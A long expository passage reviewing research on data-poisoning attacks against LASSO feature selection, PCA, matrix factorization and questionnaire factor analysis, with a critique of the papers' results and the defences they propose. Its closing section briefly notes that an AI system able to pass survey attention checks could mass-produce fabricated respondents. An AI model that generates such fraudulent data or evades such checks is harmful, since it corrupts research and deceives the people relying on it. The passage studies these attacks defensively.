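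The attack budgets were 5 each for the responses and the features. According to Li's dissertation, the response vector has a length of 11.75 and the feature table 20.02, so if the budgets are Euclidean, the attacker could change the responses by up to 43% and the features by up to 25%. The change to the responses is like moving every octane rating by almost half its typical distance from the average. The attacker also tried to promote 397 wavelengths and didn't need any particular one to be selected. The experiment shows that LASSO can be made to choose badly, but it provides little evidence about how easily someone could insert one particular wavelength.

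A simulated direction-finding experiment is a better test of precise control. Thirty sensors receive signals from four sources, and the analyst works out which of 50 directions they come from. Each signal has two components, so the analyst uses group LASSO, which penalizes the Euclidean length of each group of coefficients and so keeps or drops both components together. Li and colleagues erased one real source from the results and created a false one in another direction by altering only the sensor readings, while the other coefficients stayed almost the same.

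They argue that the altered readings look like ordinary noise and would be hard to detect. However, the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the attacker could change each component of a reading by up to 1.5, and the components are typically about 2 in size. Anyone with a second recording of the same signals would notice the change, but a receiver with only the altered readings might not, because those readings can fit the false set of sources well.

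The third experiment predicts temperatures in Brazil from six weather variables at each of 403 ocean locations. It uses sparse group LASSO, which can drop a whole location or single variables within it. The attacker could change each entry by up to 0.2, about a fifth of its typical size. This suppressed a location just off the Brazilian coast, originally the most important, and promoted another location of the attacker's choosing. R-squared on later data fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The change to each entry is modest, but the attacker needs write access to a training table with about 1.7 million entries.

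### Poisoning the selection with false records

An attacker who can only contribute new records has less freedom. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on software that detects malicious PDF files. The features are the counts of 114 keywords in each file, and a linear model fitted by squared error predicts whether the file is malicious. The researchers compared LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, whose penalty mixes the other two:

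$$\Omega(w)=\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_1+(1-\rho)\,\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The attacker adds files with fixed labels and adjusts their keyword counts, one file at a time, to raise the refitted model's loss on clean data. In the experiments, $\rho$ was 0.5 and results were averaged over five training sets of 300 files each.

With 20% false files, LASSO's classification error on new files rose from 2% to 20%. The error of the other two methods rose slightly less. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less damage.

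To measure the effect on selection, Xiao and colleagues took the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after poisoning. If the two sets share $r$ of the $d$ available features, the stability index is

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k\,(d-k)}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only as much as random choices would. For the top 30 of 114 keywords, an index of 0 means about eight keywords in common. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. Xiao and colleagues report that less than 5% poisoning, or at most 15 false files, made LASSO's choices almost random.

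An index of zero shows that the attack disrupted feature selection. It doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, because their attacker wanted a high error and wasn't trying to get particular keywords selected. The index may also exaggerate the disruption to LASSO. If LASSO keeps fewer than 30 keywords, the rest of its "top 30" all have zero weight, and their order is arbitrary.

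### Whether sparsity makes selection easier to attack

Xiao and colleagues suggest that methods which keep few features are inherently easier to poison. Ridge regression spreads its weight over many features, which limits how much any one training record can affect the ranking. LASSO concentrates its weight on a few features, which reduces the variance caused by random noise but adds some bias. On this view, the same concentration makes LASSO vulnerable to a poisoning attacker, who adds further bias, all in one direction.

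However, LASSO can also protect against worst-case changes to the data, not only random noise. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove that its square-root form minimises the worst-case error when each feature column can change by a limited amount. This limits the error of the chosen coefficients on altered data, but it doesn't guarantee that refitting to that data would select the same features. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity can't be stable, in the sense that a small change to the training data barely changes the fitted model's predictions.

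On the data above, ridge regression with a penalty of $\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$ gives floor area and rooms coefficients of 0.71 and 0.65. After the price change of length 0.38, the coefficients are 0.65 and 0.71. LASSO's coefficients go from (1.03, 0) to (0, 1.03), so an extra room in a house of the same size, which previously added nothing to the predicted price, now raises it. This supports the sparsity argument. But an analyst who used ridge regression and kept only the top feature would also switch from area to rooms. Part of the fragility therefore comes from having to choose between nearly equivalent features, whatever the penalty.

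LASSO seems to add little prediction error compared with ridge regression, which did only slightly better on the PDF files and in Müller and colleagues' warfarin test. These results give little reason to avoid LASSO if only the predictions matter, but anyone who publishes the list of selected variables should be more concerned.

### The advantage of seeing the data

Most of these attackers know the training data. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) ask how much that knowledge helps. They compare two attackers who can each add $k$ records of limited size and who succeed if they change which features LASSO selects. The data-aware attacker sees the training records before choosing what to add. The data-oblivious attacker knows the learning method and the exact distribution of the data, but not the sample.

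They prove that the gap between the attackers can be almost as large as possible. For any $k$ and any probabilities $\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$ between 0 and 1, there is a regression problem with normally distributed features in which

- LASSO finds the correct features with high probability if nobody interferes;
- no data-oblivious attacker wins with a probability above $\varepsilon_1$;
- some data-aware attacker wins with a probability of at least $\varepsilon_2$.

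The probabilities could be 1% and 99%, for example.

The proof relies on an irrelevant feature being close to the selection threshold by chance. To promote one feature, an attacker can add records with a 1 for that feature, a 1 for the response and zeros elsewhere. Each record raises the feature's product with the residuals by 1. If the threshold is 50 and an irrelevant feature happens to have a product of 46.5, four false records will get it selected. Most irrelevant features are much further from the threshold.

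Suppose each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that the attacker's $k$ false records could get selected. With 5,000 irrelevant features, the chance that there is at least one such feature is 99.3%. An attacker who sees the data can find it, but one who doesn't has to guess, because the features are statistically identical, and a guess succeeds 0.1% of the time. Spreading the false records over many features doesn't help, because the limit on each record's size leaves too little influence on each feature.

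Deng and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. On simulated data with 300 records and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker needed significantly more false records on average. In two medical datasets, each with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes, attackers who saw half of the records still couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene, because part of each coincidence lay in the records they hadn't seen. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the records was enough to help.

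The theorem applies to an attacker who will accept any change to the selected set. Deng and colleagues mention a drug company that wants a model to select an irrelevant feature so that the company can advertise a specific medicine. That company can't target just any vulnerable gene. If it saw the data, it could work out how many false records its chosen gene requires, but getting that gene selected wouldn't become easier.

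Real features also differ in ways an outsider may know about. For example, an attacker who knows that two genes nearly always vary together could target that pair without seeing the sample. This may help explain why Xiao and colleagues found no substantial difference between attackers who had the real training set and those who had a similar one. Their data had only 114 features for 300 records, and their attacker relied on general patterns in PDF files. Keeping the training data secret, which Deng and colleagues propose as a defence, should help most when there are far more features than records and the attacker would accept any false discovery.

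### Defending the selected set

In stability selection, the analyst draws many random subsamples, usually of about half the records, and runs LASSO on each. The final list contains the variables that LASSO selects in at least a set share of them, such as 60%. The method is popular as a guard against false discoveries in uncorrupted data. Werner (2021), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, points out that it also limits the damage from outliers, because a contaminated subsample counts as only one of the $B$ subsamples, however extreme its coefficients are.

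This helps only if enough subsamples contain no false records. Suppose an analyst draws subsamples of 100 from 200 records. If one record is false, half of the subsamples exclude it. If five are false, only about 3% exclude them all. In the worst case, one false record in a subsample is enough to mislead LASSO, so a single false record could cut the share of subsamples that select a genuine variable from 100% to 50% and remove that variable from the list.

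Weaker false records that work only as a group are also a problem for subsampling, because a random subsample contains, on average, the same share of them as the full dataset. If poisoning 5% of the records misleads LASSO on the full dataset, the same attack will probably mislead it on most subsamples too.

Werner therefore proposes trimmed stability selection, which counts only the variables selected by the models with the lowest training loss. Models fitted to heavily contaminated subsamples should fit badly and be excluded. Werner recommends it when contamination is likely but rare. Against a deliberate attacker, it has the same weakness as other filters based on fit. In the example with floor area and garden size, the attack left LASSO's loss exactly the same, so the loss would give no basis for rejecting the altered data.

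Analysts can also make LASSO more robust. Some versions replace the squared error with a loss such as Huber's. Sparse least trimmed squares adds a LASSO penalty to least trimmed squares, the approach TRIM approximates. Jagielski and colleagues' tests of TRIM don't show that it restored the correct selection, because they measured prediction error, and a model can predict well with the wrong one of two correlated features.

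An analyst who knows which columns an attacker could alter can penalize those columns more heavily. Xu and colleagues' result allows a different limit $c_i$ on how much each feature column can be altered, and this limit replaces $\lambda$ as the strength of that feature's penalty in square-root LASSO. A lender could set a high $c_i$ for income that applicants report themselves and a low one for debts confirmed by a credit bureau. Reported income would then be selected only on stronger evidence. This may exclude a relevant variable just because it is easy to falsify, which makes sense when setting interest rates but not when studying what causes defaults.

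Werner also proves a limit that applies to every method. The variable selection breakdown point is the smallest share of the table that an attacker must alter so that the method selects none of the relevant variables. With $p$ features and one response, this share is at most

$$\frac{1}{p+1}$$

of the entries, because the attacker can overwrite the whole response column. For the gasoline data, that is one column out of 402, or 0.25% of the table. Every record then contains a false value, so a filter that deletes bad records has nothing good to keep.

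An attacker who can't change the responses could instead overwrite the columns of the relevant features with each column's average plus random noise, so that the new values look plausible. This requires knowing which features are relevant, but one compromised sensor could corrupt a whole column in the same way by accident. The analyst can then recover the original values only from a backup or an independent measurement.

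## Distorting the hidden factors found by PCA and matrix factorization

PCA, NMF and factor analysis have no response to predict, so analysts often judge them by how well a few factors reproduce the data table. An attacker can change the factors a great deal while barely worsening that fit. Such an attack can be harder to notice than a wrongly selected variable in regression, which may eventually cause bad predictions of the response.

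### Measuring how far the components have moved

PCA gives each component a singular value, which measures how much the records vary along it. If every column is centred on its average, the singular value is the square root of the sum of the records' squared positions along the component. With 100 records, a singular value of 10 means those positions have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst keeps only the $k$ components with the largest singular values.

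Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, measure an attack by the angle between the kept components before and after it. For one component, this is the ordinary angle between two lines. Several components span a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace, and the measure is the largest angle between any direction in the old subspace and the nearest direction in the new one. An angle of zero means that the subspace hasn't changed, and an angle of 90 degrees means that the analyst has lost at least one direction completely. The angle would be 90 degrees even if the analyst lost one of four components and retained the other three.

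The attacker sees the whole table and can change every entry. A budget $\eta$ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Li and colleagues start with rank-one changes, the same kind as in the attack on a regression's feature table. Their first result covers a table with fewer records than features, in which no record is a combination of the others and the analyst keeps every component. They suggest that this happens when a system has only just begun to collect data. If $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value, the largest angle the attacker can cause is

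$$\theta=\begin{cases}\arcsin(\eta/\sigma) & \text{if } \eta\le\sigma\\ 90^\circ & \text{if } \eta>\sigma\end{cases}$$

We can picture the data along the weakest component as an arrow of length $\sigma$, whose tip the attacker can move by $\eta$ in any direction. With $\sigma=2$ and $\eta=1$, moving the tip straight sideways turns the arrow by 27 degrees. The best attack moves the tip 0.87 sideways and 0.5 back towards the start, which turns the arrow by 30 degrees. If $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma$, the attacker can replace the arrow with one at right angles to it. The same formula applies to larger tables whose records lie exactly in a $k$-dimensional subspace, with the $k$-th singular value as $\sigma$.

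### Why the gap matters

Real data rarely lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so the components that PCA drops still contain some variation. This helps the attacker, who can strengthen the largest dropped component instead of building a new one from nothing. Its singular value is already $\sigma_{k+1}$ and only has to exceed $\sigma_k$, the smallest singular value among the kept components.

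Suppose the two largest singular values are 10 and 9, and the analyst keeps one component. A rank-one attacker can raise the 9 to just over 10, which costs just over 1. It is cheaper to lower the 10 and raise the 9 by just over 0.5 each, so that they swap places. The two changes are perpendicular, so their total size is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. In general, a right angle costs

$$\frac{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}{\sqrt2}$$

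without the rank limit, and the whole gap with it. For smaller budgets, Li and colleagues' solution without the rank limit simplifies to

$$\sin 2\theta=\frac{2\,\eta\,\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_{k+1}^2-\eta^2}}{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_{k+1}^2}$$

The table applies this to a first singular value of 10.

| Budget | Largest angle if the second value is 9 | Largest angle if the second value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
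| 0.1 | 4° | 0.9° |
| 0.3 | 13° | 2.6° |
| 0.5 | 23° | 4.3° |
| 0.7 | 41° | 6.0° |
| 0.71 | 90° | 6.1° |

The angle in the middle column rises to 45 degrees and then jumps to 90. At the threshold, the two components explain equal variance, so every direction in the plane they span fits equally well. Just past the threshold, the two components have swapped places.

An attack that turns the first component by a right angle may do only modest practical damage. If the table contains only these two components, the original first component captures 55% of the variation in the genuine data and the new one captures 45%. An analyst who keeps both components gets the same plane before and after the attack. The attack mainly damages the explanation, because the analyst now reports a different direction as the most important.

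With 100 normally distributed records, a gap of 1 between the singular values is also only about one standard error, so chance could have put the two components in the wrong order. A larger sample would settle the order, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit every record. With 10,000 records and the same variances, the singular values are 100 and 90, and the gap is about ten standard errors. The attacker can still swap the components by shrinking every record's coordinate on the first by just over 5% and stretching its coordinate on the second by just under 6%.

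An analyst can apply the same formula to the singular values of the received table to get a guaranteed limit on how far the genuine components can be from the ones they see. This works because the genuine table lies within $\eta$ of the received one. This is a good reason to choose $k$ where the singular values drop sharply. If they are 10, 9 and 2, the smallest change that swaps a component has size 0.71 when the analyst keeps one component and 4.9 when they keep two.

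### Tests on random tables and gasoline

Li and colleagues first tested their attacks on random five-by-five tables, keeping three components. Each designed attack turned the subspace further than the best of 100,000 random changes of the same size. In a table of exact rank three, the rank-one attack and the attack with no rank limit were equally strong up to a budget of about 0.71 times the smallest nonzero singular value. Above that budget, the unrestricted attack immediately turned the subspace to a right angle, while the rank-one attack needed a budget equal to the full singular value. In tables of full rank, the unrestricted attack was stronger at every budget.

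The third test used principal component regression, which predicts a response from the records' positions on the first few components. Analysts often use it when features are highly correlated. Li and colleagues predicted the octane ratings of the gasoline samples from the LASSO experiment and kept four components. As the budget grew, R-squared fell on both the training and test samples, and the unlimited attack lowered it more. Li and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, but describe a "tremendous drop" at a budget of $(\sigma_4-\sigma_5)/\sqrt2$, where the fifth component replaces the fourth.

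The drop suggests that the fourth component carried much of the information about octane. The attack doesn't use the responses, so it would do little harm to a regression if the component it displaced were irrelevant to the prediction. The attack is also fairly easy to notice here because the training fit gets worse too. Using five components instead of four would probably recover most of the lost accuracy, since the displaced component would be the fifth.

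Li later proved a limit on the damage to such a regression. If $r$ is the length of the vector of residuals, then

$$|r_{\text{before}}-r_{\text{after}}|\;\le\;\lVert y\rVert_2\,\sin\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the subspaces that the columns of positions span. Swapping a table's rows and columns leaves its singular values unchanged, so the same limits on $\theta$ apply. An angle of 4 degrees can change the residuals' length by at most 7% of the length of the responses. At 90 degrees the bound isn't useful, because it allows the residuals' length to grow by the full length of the responses.

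### Adding false records instead

Most attackers can't rewrite a whole table. If an attacker can only add records, each new record of length $a$ along a component raises that component's squared singular value by $a^2$. To raise the second singular value from 9 to above 10, a single false record needs a length of just over √(100 − 81), or about 4.4. With 100 genuine records, that record would be an obvious outlier, almost five standard deviations out along the second component. This explains why an earlier attack that adds one record did much worse than Li and colleagues' attacks in the test on low-rank tables.

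The attacker can avoid creating an outlier by splitting the false record into several shorter ones, as in the attack on a regression coefficient. Sixteen false records of length 1.1 have the same effect as the single record, and placing half of them at each end of the component leaves the averages unchanged. Each one looks ordinary, but together they make up 14% of the enlarged dataset, and a larger dataset would require the same share.

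Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, study false records in recommendation systems, where the table contains users' ratings of items and most entries are missing. The method fills the gaps by assuming that a few hidden tastes explain all the ratings. Wang and Xu prove that the angle between the true and recovered subspaces satisfies

$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma_r}$$

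where $\Delta$ is the total error in the recovered table and $\sigma_r$ is that table's smallest nonzero singular value. Apart from the factor of √2, this resembles the arcsine rule above. The true table has exactly $r$ hidden tastes, so the next singular value is zero and the gap is $\sigma_r$ itself.

Wang and Xu distinguish two kinds of attack by fake users. In a targeted attack, the fake users copy honest users' tastes except on a few items that the attacker wants to promote or demote. In a mass attack, they give arbitrary ratings to many items. Wang and Xu conclude that matrix factorization resists targeted attacks, but resists mass attacks only if there are few fake users. Their simulation had 1,000 honest users, 1,000 items and ten hidden tastes, and each fake user in a targeted attack promoted two items and demoted two. The average error stayed small as these users were added. Under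 mass attacks it rose significantly, and predictions for honest users eventually became about as bad as those for fake users.

The reassuring result for targeted attacks is weaker than it looks because it concerns the average error over all items. If every prediction for one film out of 1,000 is wrong by half the rating scale, the average error barely changes, even though the attack has given the film's distributor what it wanted. The guarantee against mass attacks is also narrow. Even under the most favourable conditions, it holds only with fewer than $\sqrt n/r$ fake users among $n$ honest users with $r$ hidden tastes, which allows three fakes in the simulated system.

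### What robust PCA can repair

Robust PCA tries to separate a table's real structure from corrupted entries. A standard version writes the table $X$ as the sum of a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$, and solves

$$\min_{L,\,S}\;\lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L+S=X$$

The first norm is the sum of the singular values, which favours tables with few components. The second is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which favours few corrections. If one sensor occasionally reports wild values, the method can put them in $S$ however large they are, and the components of $L$ stay correct.

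This assumes that the corrupted entries are few and scattered, and that the components spread over many records and features, since the method couldn't otherwise distinguish a component from a corruption. Other versions allow for small noise in every entry, or for a few records that are entirely wrong. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed large sparse outliers or small dense noise, whereas their attacker designs a change to the whole table.

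Robust PCA doesn't detect the attack that swaps two components. The attack changes two singular values but no component's direction, so the altered table has the same rank as the original and its components are just as spread out. If the original table meets the method's assumptions, the altered table does too, and the method would return all of it as $L$, with nothing in $S$. Guarantees for small dense noise don't help either, because they only ensure that $L$ is close to the true table, and a table very close to the true one can still have its first two components in the wrong order.

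Robust PCA is therefore a sensible defence against an attacker who can falsify scattered entries, but not against one who can make small coordinated changes everywhere. Li left defences against coordinated changes to future work.

### The same fit from different factors

Analysts usually check NMF by its reconstruction error, $\lVert V-WH\rVert$, the distance between the table $V$ and the product of its two factor tables. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ and the refitted factors are $W'$ and $H'$, then

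$$\lVert V+\delta-W'H'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert V+\delta-WH\rVert\;\le\;\lVert V-WH\rVert+\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first step holds because the old factors are still available, so the best new ones must fit at least as well. The second follows from the triangle inequality. A small change therefore cannot cause a large reconstruction error, however much it distorts the factors.

Suppose a collection contains articles about oil prices and articles about wheat prices. Every article uses "market" and "price" ten times each. The oil articles also use "oil" once, and the wheat articles use "wheat" once. NMF with two factors recovers the two topics exactly, and no other pair of factors fits. If an attacker deletes "oil" and "wheat" everywhere, each article's word counts change by only 7%, measured by Euclidean length. All the articles then have the same word counts, so a single topic reproduces the altered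 table perfectly and nothing in the data determines the second factor. As with floor area and number of rooms, the two topics were mostly the same, so a small change was enough to remove the difference between them.

Some methods get a unique answer by assuming that every factor appears in pure form in at least one record, such as an article about oil alone. *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (2025) compares several of these methods on a table with ten factors, 50 pure records and 45 records that each mix two factors equally. The adversarial noise affected only the mixed records, but two variants of one method, SSPA(mid) and SSPA(mean), still had higher errors.

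### The Latent Feature Attack

In *LaFA*, Vu, Nebgen and colleagues (2024) first tried to attack NMF by maximizing its reconstruction error. As the inequality implies, the error ended up only slightly larger than the noise they added. Their Latent Feature Attack instead maximizes the error in the factors.

Measuring that error takes some care, because NMF can return the same factors in a different form. It may list them in any order, and it may double a factor's weights in $H$ while halving its amounts in $W$. Vu and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

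1. Rescale each factor so that its column in $W$ and its row in $H$ have the same length, which leaves their product unchanged.
2. Join the column and the row into one vector per factor.
3. Match the found factors to the true ones in the order that makes the total squared distance smallest, using a standard assignment method called the Hungarian algorithm.

The factor error is the remaining distance divided by the length of the true factors:

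$$\mathrm{FE}=\min_{\text{orderings}}\frac{\lVert F_{\text{found}}-F_{\text{true}}\rVert_F}{\lVert F_{\text{true}}\rVert_F}$$

where $F$ contains the joined vectors, and the subscript $F$ on the norms means the square root of the sum of squared entries. If every factor keeps its length and turns by the same angle, an error of 40% corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

The attacker then needs the gradient of this error with respect to the table. NMF reaches its answer through thousands of small updates, typically about 10,000, and tracing the gradient back through all of them means storing every step. Implicit differentiation avoids this. Once NMF has converged, one more update leaves the factors unchanged. If $y$ contains all the entries of $W$ and $H$, $x$ contains the entries of the table, and $g$ is one update, then $y=g(x,y)$. Differentiating both sides gives

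$$\frac{dy}{dx}=(I-J_y)^{-1}J_x$$

where $J_y$ and $J_x$ contain the derivatives of a single update with respect to the factors and the table. The attack on linear regression uses the same idea, with a zero gradient in place of the unchanged factors. An attacker can feed the result into projected gradient descent, and Vu and colleagues ran 40 steps on each real dataset.

| Data | Memory, tracing every update | Memory, implicit | Time, tracing every update | Time, implicit |
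|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 278 MB | 186 MB | 12 s | 20 s |
| Genomes | 110 MB | 30 MB | 36 s | 18 s |
| Faces | 8.4 GB | 6.0 GB | 76 s | 298 s |
| Swimmer figures | too much to run | about 3 GB | – | 396 s |
| Handwritten digits | – | about 10 GB | – | 5,214 s |

The implicit method always needed less memory, but it was slower on two of the three datasets where both methods ran. It is still impractical for large tables because $J_x$ has one entry for every combination of a factor entry and a table entry. For the full digits dataset, with 70,000 images of 784 pixels each and ten factors, $J_x$ would have almost 40 trillion entries. The reported 10 GB could hold only a tiny fraction of these, so the test presumably used a few hundred images.

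### What the attack did to the factors

The synthetic table had 100 rows and 200 columns and was built from three known signals. The first two each had a smooth bump and a spike. The third combined the two bumps and added its own spike, so only the spikes stopped it from being a mixture of the other two. Changing the table by about 3% caused a factor error of 40%. The reconstruction error stayed about as large as the added noise, so an analyst expecting 3% measurement noise would have had no reason to worry. When the limit on the change to each entry was doubled, the spike disappeared and the three factors collapsed into two.

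Vu and colleagues also tried the attack that a person who understood the data would have guessed, which is to move the table gradually towards a version without spikes. This attack had to change the table by about 18% to reach the same factor error, about six times the change that the gradient search needed.

The real datasets gave mixed results, most of which appear only in charts:

- On the genome data, the factor error rose in proportion to the attack's size.
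- On 471 photographs of faces with five factors, limits of 0.002 to 0.008 per pixel visibly distorted the factors and introduced new components.
- On 256 drawings of a swimmer with 16 factors, the error rose only at higher limits than on the genome and face data. In a test that limited the overall ℓ2 size of the change, the swimmers' outlines became distorted, most clearly at a limit of 0.45.
- On handwritten digits with ten factors, the error rose sharply at low limits.

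Pixel values run from 0 to 1. In an ordinary image with 256 grey levels, a change of 0.002 is half a level, so saving the altered file could remove part of the smallest attacks. A change of 0.008 is about two levels, so it would survive saving, and hardly anyone would see it.

Vu and colleagues attribute the swimmer dataset's resistance to its cleaner, more distinctive factors. This fits the synthetic result and the two-topic example, because an attacker has to erase more to make distinctive factors look alike. Faces differ in subtler ways. The analyst's choice of five factors may also matter for the faces, because the data may not clearly determine that many even before the attack. NMF starts from random values, so two runs on the same unaltered photographs could return different factors. Part of the measured error could reflect this ambiguity, so a fair test would compare the error with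 the difference between repeated runs on clean data.

### Why a stability theorem doesn't prevent this

These results seem to contradict a 2008 theorem by Laurberg and colleagues. As Vu and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that $V=WH$ exactly and that $W$ and $H$ are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Under those assumptions, the error in the factors stays within any chosen limit if the change to $V$ is small enough.

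The theorem guarantees that such a size exists but doesn't give its value. In the collection of oil and wheat articles, it must be below 7%, because a change of 7% leaves the second factor undetermined. If the attacker only halved the counts of "oil" and "wheat", the two topics would remain distinct and the factors would change only slightly. Vu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed the spikes gradually. The factor error at first grew in proportion to the change, consistent with the theorem, and then jumped.

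An attack of 3% is consistent with the theorem, because 3% was already too large for that table and that level of accuracy. The theorem also describes the best possible fit to a table that has an exact, unique factorization. Real tables contain noise, analysts rarely know whether their factors are unique, and the usual algorithms can stop before they find the best fit. Vu and colleagues' experiments also used updates designed for a measure of fit other than the theorem's norm.

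### Adversarially trained NMF

Adversarial training can be adapted to NMF by fitting the factors to the worst permitted version of the table. Cai, Tan and Févotte (2021), in *Adversarially-Trained Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, imagine an attacker who adds a table $R$ of limited size, and solve a version with a penalty in place of the fixed limit:

$$\min_{W,H\ge0}\;\max_{R:\,V+R\ge0}\;\lVert V+R-WH\rVert_F^2-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_F^2$$

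A small $\lambda$ means a strong attacker, and $\lambda$ has to be above 1 or the attacker could make the error infinite. For fixed factors, each entry has a simple worst case:

$$R=\max\left\{\frac{V-WH}{\lambda-1},\;-V\right\}$$

The attacker pushes every entry further from its fitted value, but never below zero. For example, when $\lambda=2$, the attacker raises an entry of 5 to 6 if its fitted value is 4. The method then refits the factors to the altered table and repeats.

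Cai and colleagues removed entries from the data table and tested how well the factors predicted them. These are the root mean squared errors with half of the entries removed. The third column gives the errors for an earlier method by Luo, Zhang and Huang, in which the attacker alters one of the factor tables instead of the data.

| Data | Standard NMF | Earlier adversarial NMF | Cai and colleagues ($\lambda=2$) |
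|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.41 | 7.44 | 6.27 |
| Faces | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Moffett (aerial images) | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| Madonna (aerial images) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.131 |

The new method predicted missing entries best on all four datasets, though the earlier method ran with its default settings and might have done better with tuning. But the test didn't include an attack or measure whether the factors were correct. The face factors at $\lambda=2$ looked noisier than those of standard NMF.

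There is also reason to doubt that the imaginary attacker explains the improvement. If altered entries could be negative, the attacker's best response would multiply the squared error of every factorization by $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, so the best factors would be exactly those of standard NMF. Any benefit must therefore come from the rule that altered entries stay non-negative, or from the algorithm's search. The search is unusual because each round refits the factors to a table that exaggerates the previous round's errors, and Cai and colleagues report that the error keeps oscillating when $\lambda$ is small.

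The method is poorly matched to the Latent Feature Attack because it trains against an attacker that maximizes the reconstruction error, a goal that Vu and colleagues found ineffective for distorting factors. Training against changes that maximize the factor error would be more relevant, but it would require a computationally intensive attack in every round.

### False answers in questionnaires

Psychologists often use factor analysis to decide how many traits a questionnaire measures. If an attacker adds large independent noise to the answers to one question, the first component of PCA on unscaled data may mostly reflect that question, while factor analysis can treat the extra variation as specific to it. To create a false factor in factor analysis, an attacker therefore has to alter the answers to several questions together.

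Careless survey respondents can distort the hidden factors by accident. Questionnaires often include some reverse-worded statements, such as "I rarely feel anxious" in a test of anxiety, and researchers flip those scores before the analysis. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout then appears very anxious on the regular statements and very calm on the reversed ones.

Suppose six questions measure one trait, with three worded in reverse. Answers run from 1 to 5 with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5 after flipping the answers to the reversed questions. If 10% of the respondents instead give the same extreme answer throughout, half of them always 1 and half always 5, the correlation between questions worded the same way rises to 0.65. The correlation between questions worded in opposite ways falls to 0.04, so the questionnaire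 seems to measure two almost unrelated traits.

A common rule keeps a factor if it explains more variance than a single question does. Under this rule, the false second factor appears once about 2.5% of respondents answer this way. Random clicking does much less harm. If 10% of respondents choose each of the five answers equally often, every correlation falls to about 0.41, but the data still show one trait.

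Hiding a real factor takes more false answers. Suppose the six questions measure two unrelated traits, three questions each, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions on the same trait. Fabricated respondents can make the traits look related by scoring at the top on both or at the bottom on both. The second factor fails the same rule only when such respondents make up more than 20% of the sample.

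A check for identical answers would catch the careless respondents in the first case. It might miss the fabricated respondents in the second, because they answer reversed questions correctly and look like people with two strong traits. An attacker could also vary the fabricated answers slightly and use an AI system like Westwood's, which passes attention checks, to produce them in large numbers.

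These percentages follow from the assumed correlations and very extreme answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how vulnerable real questionnaires are. Li and colleagues designed their attacks for PCA, and Vu and colleagues for NMF. Neither group tested factor analysis, so their results don't show how many fabricated respondents an attacker would need to change the number of traits in a published questionnaire.
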